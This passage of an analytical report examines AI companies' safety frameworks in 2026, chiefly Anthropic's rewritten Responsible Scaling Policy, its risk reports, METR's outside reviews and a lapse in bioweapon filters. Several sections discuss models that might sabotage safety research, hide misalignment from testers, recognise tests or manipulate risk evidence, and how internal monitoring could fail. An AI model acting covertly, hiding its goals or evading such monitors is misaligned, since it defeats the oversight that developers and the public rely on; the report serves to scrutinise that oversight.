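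Anthropic also listed circumstances that would cast doubt on its argument, including a score above 60 per cent on the side-task test, at least a fivefold increase in one kind of training, and a critical safety research function in which no human expert regularly checks the model's work. These resemble if-then rules, and an outsider with the right information could check whether any of the circumstances had occurred. But Anthropic did not explain why it set the side-task threshold at 60 per cent when Opus 4.6 had scored 18 per cent, and crossing a threshold would prompt more investigation but not require any particular safeguard.

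The companies that wrote the safety arguments also made most of the choices that determined their conclusions. Google DeepMind left "severe harm" undefined. Anthropic decided which pathways to include and what counted as a moderate or strong protection, and neither of its reports specified how much risk would have been too much. Outsiders could see that Opus 4.5 had narrowly exceeded the cut-off on Anthropic's AI research tests, even though the number meant little, but they couldn't tell how many more protections would have to weaken before the risk rose from "very low" to "low".

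A company using such an argument to decide on a release would face a further problem, because METR's agreement about Opus 4.6 rested partly on the model's record in public use, which an unreleased model does not have.

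## New framework texts and how much they leave to judgment, February to July 2026

Anthropic's policy did not strictly require either of the company's sabotage reports. On 24 February 2026, two weeks after publishing the report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced that policy with a complete rewrite, version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version requires the company to publish a risk report on all its public models every three to six months. It no longer specifies which protections future models would need, and it drops the commitment to hold back dangerous models until their protections are adequate. Anthropic had revised the new text four times by 8 July.

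### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which a restriction that would help everyone if all developers accepted it may do harm if only one does. Anthropic argued that if one company paused to build better protections while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious company would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In 2023 it had taken nearly the opposite view, that another company's dangerous model did not make a dangerous model of its own acceptable.

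The problem is real, but Anthropic's conclusion also depends on the claim that the world is safer with Anthropic developing frontier AI than with one fewer company doing so. That claim is hard to check, and the company has an obvious interest in believing it.

Anthropic also thought that nobody could yet write good fixed rules. It could not give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which protections would then be enough, and it had found lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid". In the new policy, it therefore asks developers for arguments. Anthropic admitted that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It would prefer outside bodies, ideally regulators with similar standards in different countries, to decide which developers must make such arguments and which arguments are adequate.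 Anthropic would judge its own arguments because no such body existed.

A further reason is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that such a declaration could oblige the company to build very costly protections or even pause. That incentive could matter for a model as close to a threshold as Opus 4.6. Requiring less after a declaration makes an honest one more likely, but it also means the company does less when a model crosses a threshold.

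### Thresholds, recommendations and company plans

Version 3.0 has four thresholds. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Threshold in version 3.0 | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon: significant help to people with basic technical training | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
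| Novel chemical or biological weapons: significant help towards damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use; advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND Level 4 |
| High-stakes sabotage: a heavily used model with sensitive access could plausibly raise the odds of a later catastrophe | Describe the model's abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the risk in risk reports | A strong argument that models will not carry out such sabotage |
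| Automated research: a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments, better red-teaming, risk reports | Strong arguments about state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models' own goals |

RAND is a research institute, and Level 4 on its security scale would protect model weights from theft by state-level attackers.

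Anthropic expects to meet its recommendations on known weapons and on sabotage, though it gives no guarantee. It makes no such prediction for novel weapons, and for automated research it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk. So if a model could help an expert team design a new pathogen, Anthropic could follow its policy by extending its current filters to more topics without strengthening them, even though it believes a developer in that position probably needs security against states. The old policy reserved stricter standards, called ASL-4, for such models but never clearly defined them. The new text uses safety levels only as names for protections that Anthropic already has.

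The policy does not define a "strong argument", but it describes what one would probably include. An argument about sabotage can be simple at first and rest mainly on what the model cannot do. As models improve, it will need support from code review, monitoring, limits on access and evidence about the model's tendencies. The recommendations for automated research are more demanding. Protections should work even against the chief executive. Analysts should also consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence, because those systems may by then be doing much of the risk assessment; Anthropic had already used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing that model.

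Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic dropped its threshold for AI that could replace a junior researcher, along with its promise of the affirmative case that went with it. Anthropic also removed radiological weapons, nuclear weapons and cyberattacks from the policy without explaining why. A separate document that it wrote to comply with California law still covers all three.

In an appendix, Anthropic says when it would delay a model for safety. If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, and Anthropic's protections are weaker than theirs. Neither promise applies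 if even one competitor is close behind with poor protections, the situation that motivated the rewrite. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better protection that costs no more to adopt, but this promise does not require delay.

Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start with demanding future protections, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. It now starts with modest protections and promises stronger ones only if competitors adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead. In April, version 3.1 added that the company would also "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances. This is a useful statement of attitude, but nobody could find Anthropic in breach of it.

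### Roadmap goals

Anthropic wanted to keep the pressure that its old deadlines had put on staff, so its new policy requires a public Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy work. Anthropic may change these goals, which are not hard commitments, but will "strive to avoid" making them easier simply because it cannot reach them. It will grade its progress in public.

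Meeting some of the goals shows more than meeting others. Anthropic had completed two by 2 April, by launching its planned "moonshot" security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is easy to verify but does not show that anyone is safer, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

Anthropic's goal for red-teaming was better designed. The company aimed to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters that would match or beat the combined efforts of participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find them. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from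 April to September. The bounties provided an external benchmark, which few of Anthropic's other measures had, although its own staff made the comparison.

### Risk reports and who approves them

A risk report covers every model Anthropic has released and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks than those. It automatically covers any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Staff must describe how harm could occur, the evidence on capabilities and behaviour, and the protections and how well they work. They must then estimate the absolute risk that remains from each threat and from all of them together. They must also review what has changed since the last report, including any protection Anthropic weakened and any roadmap goal it missed.

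The report also has to explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify the risks, and why. The old standard required the company to keep risk at an acceptable level. Under the new one, a company that believes its work does great good can justify a great deal of risk, and Anthropic sets no limit on how much.

The decision procedure in version 3.0 has four steps. Subject experts draft the report, and separate internal reviewers look for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence. Anthropic will also "usually" seek comments from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with any plans that depend on it. Finally, they send the report, their decisions and the internal criticism to the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect part of the Board. The Board and the Trust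 must approve the report only if reasoning about marginal risk plays a major role in the decision.

Anthropic must get a full external review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted. A highly capable model is one past the automated-research threshold, and a report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether its conclusions are right. The ability to help design a new pathogen would not by itself trigger a review, however much Anthropic removed from the report. For models past the research threshold, the redaction condition has some logic, since outsiders can assess a nearly complete public report themselves. But Anthropic's executives, Board and Trust decide whether the redactions are significant. The company said it was working towards regular public reviews and knew of no well-established organisations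 or procedures for them.

If a review takes place, its terms are fairly strong. The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers cannot have close personal relationships with anyone there. The reviewers receive a version of the report with almost nothing removed. They may publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They have 30 days to comment, starting up to a week after the report goes to the Board, so their findings may appear more than a month after the executives have approved the report.

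Later versions strengthened one check and weakened another. Version 3.2, of 29 April, let the Trust request an external review, which may be private, and approve the reviewers, so it can act even when the two conditions do not hold. In version 3.4, Anthropic replaced its promise that "separate" reviewers would criticise the draft with a promise to seek comprehensive internal feedback. The changelog mentions a change in how Anthropic uses that feedback but gives no specific reason. This vagueness is a problem because a draft's authors are the people most exposed to confirmation bias.

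Version 3.4 also narrowed the group of employees who see the full report. Under the February rules, this group was all staff with regular clearance. Under the July rules, it is at least 200 people, and the rest see a lightly redacted version. Anthropic said some relevant information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That is reasonable, but the company also relies on employees to object if the public version hides too much, and fewer of them can now compare it with the full report. In return, the company must disclose every redaction in the public version and briefly justify it where it can.

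### Marginal risk

Under marginal-risk reasoning, a company could conclude that the risk from AI is high and release a model anyway. The marginal risk from developer $i$ is $R - R_{-i}$, where $R$ is the risk with every developer's models available and $R_{-i}$ is the risk if developer $i$ withdrew its own.

Suppose five companies offer equally helpful models with equally weak filters, and an attacker needs only one of them. The chance of a disastrous attack is 1 per cent if no model is available and 2 per cent if at least one is. If one company withdraws its model, the attacker uses another and the risk stays at 2 per cent. Each company can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, although the five together have doubled the risk.

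Anthropic tried to limit this problem by requiring its reports to state the absolute risk, even if its own contribution is small. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies continuing partly on the grounds that its own share is small, the report must also compare its models and protections with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and press for regulation. The Board and the Trust must approve the report if this argument plays a "major role", but the policy does not specify who decides whether it does.

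The reasoning works best for misuse, where one model can substitute for another, and much less well for misalignment. A model that sabotages safety research inside Anthropic does the same damage there no matter what other companies release or how careless they are.

Google DeepMind made a similar distinction in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework. When judging whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider which other models are publicly available and how well protected they are, but the framework does not list this consideration for deploying models that could automate AI research. Google DeepMind is less careful about security, where it may treat its protection of model weights as adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every developer used that test, they could all pass with poor security. OpenAI requires itself to stay more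 protective than the competitor, which at least prevents it from lowering its protections to the competitor's level.

### How the threshold wording changed

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison published two months before Anthropic's rewrite, found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Critics of safety frameworks often suspect that companies move the thresholds as their models approach them, and this finding gives some support to a broader version of that worry. Scores were lowest for risk analysis and evaluation, where combining the best score by any company on each criterion gives only 39 per cent.

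Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research twice in five months. In version 3.0 of its framework, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. This could have meant doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity is easier, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the results. In version 3.1, dated 2 April, Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of progress. In its example, computing and efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a combined factor of 9. Doubling that pace would fit two such years of progress into one, for a factor of $9^2 = 81$.

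Under the new definition, the threshold was crossed if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the company observed or expected a doubling in the pace of progress that was plausibly due in large part to automation. The baseline for that doubling changed from the pace in 2018–2024 to the pace Anthropic would expect if AI were contributing little to research, which nobody can observe.

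Anthropic's version 3.1 required the actual or expected pace of progress to be at least double the hypothetical pace without AI. Version 3.4, of 8 July, also requires it to be at least double the fastest pace Anthropic had sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. The two versions could give different results if progress without AI would have fallen to half its historical best, perhaps because computing had become scarce, and AI tools restored it to that best. The pace would then be double the hypothetical pace but only equal to the historical best, so it would satisfy version 3.1 but not version 3.4.

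The July condition is stricter than the April one, because every case that meets it also meets the April condition, but not the reverse. The July condition also requires that a continuing trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that the trend "could" do so.

Anthropic's reason for the July change, the case just described, is a good one. If AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, the overall pace may stay constant, whereas the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway progress in which AI improves AI. The change also restored a comparison with a real historical pace, as in version 3.0, which outsiders have a better chance of estimating than a hypothetical one. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

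*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports, citing a stock market filing, that Anthropic determined in November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. This also counts against the suspicion that Anthropic rewrote the definition to avoid that result, although crossing the threshold was less burdensome than it would have been under the old policy.

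The threshold for novel weapons is harder to judge. In version 3.3, of 26 May, Anthropic lowered the harm required from damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 to comparable or worse damage, but raised the amount of help required. Previously, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help a capable team. Now it has to substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, so that a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes could carry out the whole project, from design to release. A model that got such a team through most of the stages might fall short.

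The new wording is more concrete and compares the model with a world with only the best AI systems of 2023, so the threshold does not rise as competitors' models improve. But Anthropic had admitted substantial uncertainty about whether Opus 4.6 was below the old version of this threshold, and in its changelog it explained the revision only as a way to "better track the threat model of concern", which is too little to test. It was open about the changes and published marked-up comparisons of the texts, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on each revised threshold.

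The clearest evidence for the critics is Anthropic's February rewrite of its framework, which dropped the junior-researcher threshold two weeks after the company wrote that it could barely rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed it. Anthropic had already objected to relying on such subjective assessments, and the new sabotage threshold still requires it to report on misalignment. But the company must now describe the risk rather than show that it has been reduced to acceptable levels, as the old affirmative case required. The framework recommends a strong argument that there will be no sabotage, and Anthropic expects to provide one.

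### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind kept more of the threshold design. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced version 3.0 in September 2025. The company added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes settings. It also promised "holistic assessments" ending in an explicit decision on whether the risk was acceptable. It already reviewed a safety case before releasing a model that had reached a critical level. It now extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research, where a misaligned model could do harm without being released.

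Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for significant but less extreme risks. One covers stealth and situational awareness, the two abilities Google DeepMind had tested in its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that reaches a tracked level needs an assessment of the risk left after mitigation, and one that reaches a critical level also needs a safety case. At the tracked level for stealth, the company can accept the risk either because protections have reduced it enough or because the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. The second reason gives alignment evidence a formal role it did not have in the Gemini safety case, which relied on the model's lack of dangerous abilities.

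After an alert, Google DeepMind staff may now raise the alert threshold if they conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. A model below all the thresholds automatically counts as acceptable, so the company does not have to argue that it is safe. For any other model, the company weighs the protections against the risk while "balancing safety with innovation", and it acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

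OpenAI kept its High and Critical thresholds, and the consequence of crossing one is more definite than at the other two companies.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | The calendar, a much more capable model, or one of four thresholds | Alerts, tracked levels and critical levels | High and Critical thresholds |
| What the company must then do | Publish a risk assessment and carry out its own plans | Bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level | Have sufficient safeguards before release; halt development at Critical |
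| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also Board and Trust if marginal risk is decisive | An internal governance body | Chief executive or delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Main public document | Risk report, with every redaction disclosed | Model card | System card |

The three frameworks leave different things to judgment. At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, an assessment team can still avoid most of the work by showing that a model is below the thresholds, so disputes are likely to be about whether a model has crossed one. Anthropic's staff have to write a full argument whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. Outsiders therefore learn more about Anthropic's reasoning but can predict less about what the company will do with a dangerous model.

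### Reactions to the rewrite

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to Anthropic's new policy, mainly because the company had dropped its commitment to pause, but they became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought a pause likely, and the old policy had always had an escape clause. If Anthropic was never going to pause, they preferred it to admit this. They also valued the risk reports, because no other frontier company gave such a structured account of its decisions to proceed or of its internal models.

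They still saw a drawback in the change, because a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have led governments to act. A report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable but justified a release would not have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would cite the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding any transparency. And because Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses its own redactions, it would "effectively be grading its own homework". They suggested easy ways to bind the company further, such as a minimum budget for roadmap goals or Board approval before it releases any model above a certain capability level. Anthropic had adopted neither by July, although the Trust's new powers over external review partly addressed the complaint about self-reporting.

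Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, was harsher. In October 2026 he listed the new policy among nine complaints about Anthropic because it abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. He also objected that Anthropic's legal compliance framework has no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

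Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered on 21 October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. He also argued that Anthropic had made many sacrifices for safety, including its extensive public reports and system cards. His best example was Claude Mythos. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had models of that class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei thought the delay had probably lost the company a significant part of its lead of several months.

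The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold a model back at its own expense. But cyberattacks are not among the four thresholds in version 3.0, so nobody could have used the policy to predict the delay, or to object if the company had released the model in February. Mowshowitz accepted that the decisions on Amodei's list had been costly, but thought that Anthropic had been forced into several of them by other legitimate considerations, including some that the public could not see.

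## Two Anthropic risk reports and their outside reviews, February to November 2026

Anthropic's first risk report under its new policy is dated 24 February 2026, the day the company adopted the policy. Most of the analysis concerns Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low". It rated the risks from sabotage and from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel weapons low, with "substantial uncertainty". It concluded that its work to date passed a cost-benefit test for society as a whole.

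The section on sabotage follows the report on Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had published two weeks earlier. The section on automated research was new and, at five pages, is the shortest of the four, although Anthropic thought the stakes could be a multiple of those in any other section. If AI systems did most of the research in a field such as cyberwarfare, or in AI itself, whoever controlled them could gain a large lead over everyone else. Systems with dangerous goals of their own could use the new technology to pursue those goals.

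### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research and that the risk was therefore low. The company used AI research as an early proxy for every other field because it understood AI research best.

The automated tests could no longer support that argument, because Opus 4.6 had scored close to the maximum on most tasks in one internal set and had passed the rule-out mark on another. Anthropic also tracked how much more computing an older model would have needed to match a newer one. This suggested that exponential progress had been fairly steady for about a year, but the company had low confidence in the result, so the argument depended on the survey.

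Anthropic reported that none of the 16 technical staff it surveyed thought Opus 4.6 was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Staff wrote that the model could not manage a loosely defined task for a week and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent. Some of their experience was with earlier versions of the model.

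The survey question included a margin of safety. Replacing one junior researcher is much easier than automating all of a company's research, so a model that cannot do the first is very unlikely to do the second. A fairly crude survey might have been enough if it had clearly shown that the model could not replace a junior researcher.

### What METR found in May

Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and a summary of how staff had handled the answers, neither of which appears in the public report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several problems with them.

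The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45 per cent had to pick the same answer as someone who put it at zero. If all 16 had put it at 45 per cent, Anthropic could have reported the same result.

Only 11 of the 16 chose that answer at first. Anthropic staff messaged the other five to ask what they had meant, and concluded that these five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic judged that this person "was clearly answering something different" and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR said this counted a missing response as a negative one.

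METR had no reason to think that anyone had strongly pressured the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. The procedure was still lopsided, because Anthropic looked for misunderstandings only among people whose answers implied more risk. Answers that implied less risk were counted even if the person had misread the question.

The survey's wording was also leading. Its title mentioned ASL-4, the stricter set of protections under the old policy, and the table containing the main question asked about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered this a minor problem and was more worried about whether people can judge such things at all. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of what people report about their own work. It especially doubted that staff could estimate the best possible performance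 of a model they had barely used.

Even with better survey answers, "cannot fully automate research" would not have established "low risk". METR pointed out that AI could do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people still chose the direction of the research. If those tasks take 80 per cent of the time on a project and AI cuts that time almost to nothing, the project finishes about five times as fast, unless it has to wait for computing power, even though the research is not fully automated. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, but said it was "uncertain" whether this was enough to call the risk low. It also wanted an explicit argument for using AI research as an early proxy for other dangerous fields, since one of those might speed up first.

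METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it rejected the idea that Anthropic's report had shown this. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone.

To illustrate the distinction with invented numbers, suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that Opus 4.6 could, with better tools, replace a junior researcher. If it could, there might still be a 50 per cent chance that a survey like this one would find nobody who thought so, because few staff had pushed the model to its limits. If it could not, the survey would almost certainly find nobody. The result therefore lowers the reader's estimate from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent, which is hardly "very low" for a danger of this size.

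METR went further by relying on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that it had automated a dangerous field. If a model with that ability would go unnoticed for so long only one time in twenty, the reader's estimate of the chance that this model has it falls from 5 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. So the conclusion can be right even if the report is inadequate. By the time METR finished, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

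Most of METR's recommendations were easy to carry out. It suggested offering an answer such as "under 1 per cent", asking more people, and using neutral wording. It also recommended tracking indicators that might show acceleration earlier, such as Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency and research spending.

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements in March and a draft of its review in April, and Anthropic planned corrections in response. When a company corrects its report before the review comes out, the review can look milder than it was. METR therefore published two versions of its review, one based on the report as it had received it and one that assumed the corrections, and recommended the first.

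### The misalignment argument of August 2026

On 14 August, Anthropic published its second risk report, a 186-page document covering the period to 15 July. The section on misalignment focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model Anthropic had no plans to release.

Anthropic distinguished misalignment problems it already knew about from unknown ones. It split the unknown ones into pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour almost everywhere, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in certain situations. It treated misalignment that somebody deliberately builds into a model as a separate category. Six of its eight claims fit into a table.

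| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful | Would protections prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (claim 2) | Likely (claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Expected harm is low (claim 4) | Likely (claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very unlikely (claim 3) | Somewhat likely (claim 6) |
| Deliberately engineered | Risk is low (claim 8) | Part of claim 8 |

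The whole table depends on the other two claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. Claim 7 is that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient, in that it misses no important route to catastrophe.

A simple formula shows how the claims combine. Let $H_k$ be the expected harm from misalignment of kind $k$ if nothing stopped it, and $m_k$ the share of that harm that protections prevent. The remaining risk is

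$$R = \sum_k H_k (1 - m_k).$$

The $H_k$ are small according to claims 2, 3 and 4, and the $m_k$ are fairly large according to claims 5 and 6. Claim 7 is needed because leaving something out would make the sum too low. Claim 1 affects both factors, since a model good at acting covertly could hide its misalignment from testers and its actions from monitors.

The protections are weakest against unknown pervasive misalignment, where Anthropic claims only that they are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument there rests mostly on claim 3, that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. Anthropic gives four reasons for claim 3. Its experience with earlier models suggests that this kind of misalignment is unlikely, and its experience with training processes that staff designed adversarially suggests that it is somewhat unlikely. The training of these particular models is also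 somewhat unlikely to have produced it, and the alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

None of the four lines of evidence is strong enough alone to establish "very unlikely", but together they can be if they are independent. Suppose a reader begins with even odds that the model is sound, and each line of evidence is three times as likely to turn up if it is sound as if it is not. Four independent lines reduce the odds that the model is unsound to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1 per cent. If the four overlap so much that they are worth only two independent lines, the odds are 1 to 9 and the probability is 10 per cent.

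Some overlap seems unavoidable, because if models can hide pervasive misalignment from Anthropic's testers, the clean record of earlier models and the clean assessment of the new ones could both be wrong for the same reason.

Anthropic listed four limitations. Three concern problems that testers might miss: models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, they may recognise tests more often than it believes, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects. The fourth is that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, which would make earlier models a poor guide to later ones. In safety cases, such limitations are called defeaters, and each can be matched to a claim it would weaken.

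Claim 5 depends heavily on what happens inside Anthropic, where the company thinks a catastrophe is more likely to start than among its customers. Its protections there include automated checks of how staff and systems use the models, restrictions that block some actions in advance, and reviews of code changes. Anthropic made separate arguments about reversible harm, irreversible harm, and slightly poor work spread over many tasks. It also described the limits of its monitoring and included Claude's own review of the risk assessment. That review may catch errors, but it is a weak check on whether Claude is misaligned.

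Anthropic raised its verdict on misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". In one respect this improves on the previous change of report, from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, when the verdict stayed the same even though several protections had weakened. But neither term has a number attached, so readers can't tell how large the change is. The policy also doesn't require Anthropic to do anything differently when a risk is "low".

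### Eleven months without filters on contractor traffic

The most serious disclosure in August concerned known biological weapons. Anthropic's main protection against them is a set of automated filters, or classifiers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on traffic from the company's contractors between May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed them, and April 2026. The gap covered 133 million exchanges, or about 400,000 a day.

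Anthropic's February report had listed the classifiers among its protections and said that Anthropic manually vetted any user exempt from them. The contractors were in effect exempt, though nobody had approved this. Anthropic had not noticed, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside review of the August report. Anthropic now raised its February risk assessment from "very low but not negligible", though no higher than "low".

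The danger this created depends on who the contractors were and what they asked. They are a smaller and more easily identified group than the general public, so an attacker would have had to get hired or steal someone's access. Still, this is very close to the "obvious defeater" in the small biology-model safety case described earlier, which was an insider using a version without filters.

Anthropic's safeguard testing was poorly suited to finding this failure. If filters stop a share $e$ of dangerous requests wherever they run, and they run on a share $c$ of traffic, they stop about $c \times e$ of all dangerous requests, assuming those requests are spread evenly. Bug bounties and expert red-teaming measure $e$, but even thousands of hours of testing may reveal nothing about $c$, because the testers always use a filtered route. Dangerous requests are also not spread evenly if an attacker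 knows about an unfiltered route, and $e$ makes no difference on that route.

A safeguard claim therefore needs evidence that the protection works and that it is switched on everywhere the argument assumes. The second kind of evidence is fairly easy to collect, for instance by regularly sending harmless test requests through every route. In Anthropic's February argument, that evidence was incomplete. The outside review didn't cover this gap either, since METR had reviewed only the section on automated research and not the two on weapons.

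The episode also counts in favour of periodic reports. Contractor traffic would have been outside the scope of a threshold test of Opus 4.6, and a system card covers one release and is then finished. The risk report had to cover protections as well as models, so Anthropic had a written claim to correct, and the requirement to write another report within six months gave it an occasion to do so. It told the public that a past verdict had been too favourable, which companies rarely volunteer. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to be sceptical of these reports. He would have expected mistakes at least this bad, but not that Anthropic would choose to disclose them. His praise assumes that the company had not left out something worse.

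However, the February verdict was wrong from the start and took almost six months to correct. One important filter had been off on a large stream of traffic for most of a year without anyone noticing. This is a reason to put less weight on other statements that a protection is in place, including those about internal monitoring on which the new misalignment argument depends.

### METR's October review

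METR reviewed the misalignment section first, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions in response to its comments.

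Reviewers who have only the text can test its logic, for example by asking whether four overlapping lines of evidence justify "very unlikely" or whether the list of threats is complete. They are much less likely to find a false statement of fact. METR had uncovered Anthropic's mistake about training in the 2025 pilot by asking questions. Careful reading alone would not have revealed that mistake, or that the filters were off for contractors. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced deeper access for independent evaluators in October, and METR expected different terms in future.

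### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had a harder case to make about automated research in its August report than in its February one. Its best task-based tests had saturated. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the company's production code. Anthropic still judged the risk low, but with less conviction than in February, when its table of verdicts had put the risk at "very low".

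Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated research since February, when it asked whether a model could replace a person. The new threshold was based on whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. In the public report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR could compare this with the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports its findings. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that figures for one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

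The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate but misleading, because a reader would take "not yet" to mean that the company knew it was below the threshold. If an estimate is just below two and is equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that the true value is above two is nearly a half. Anthropic believed the estimate was probably too high, which lowers that chance, but not enough to make "not yet" a fair summary. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

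METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

These two findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to provide warning of runaway progress before it becomes catastrophic. But in February, Anthropic had inferred low risk from the model's lack of ability. That argument fails once it is plausible that a model has crossed the threshold, so a finding of low risk then needs other support.

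### How fast Anthropic was moving

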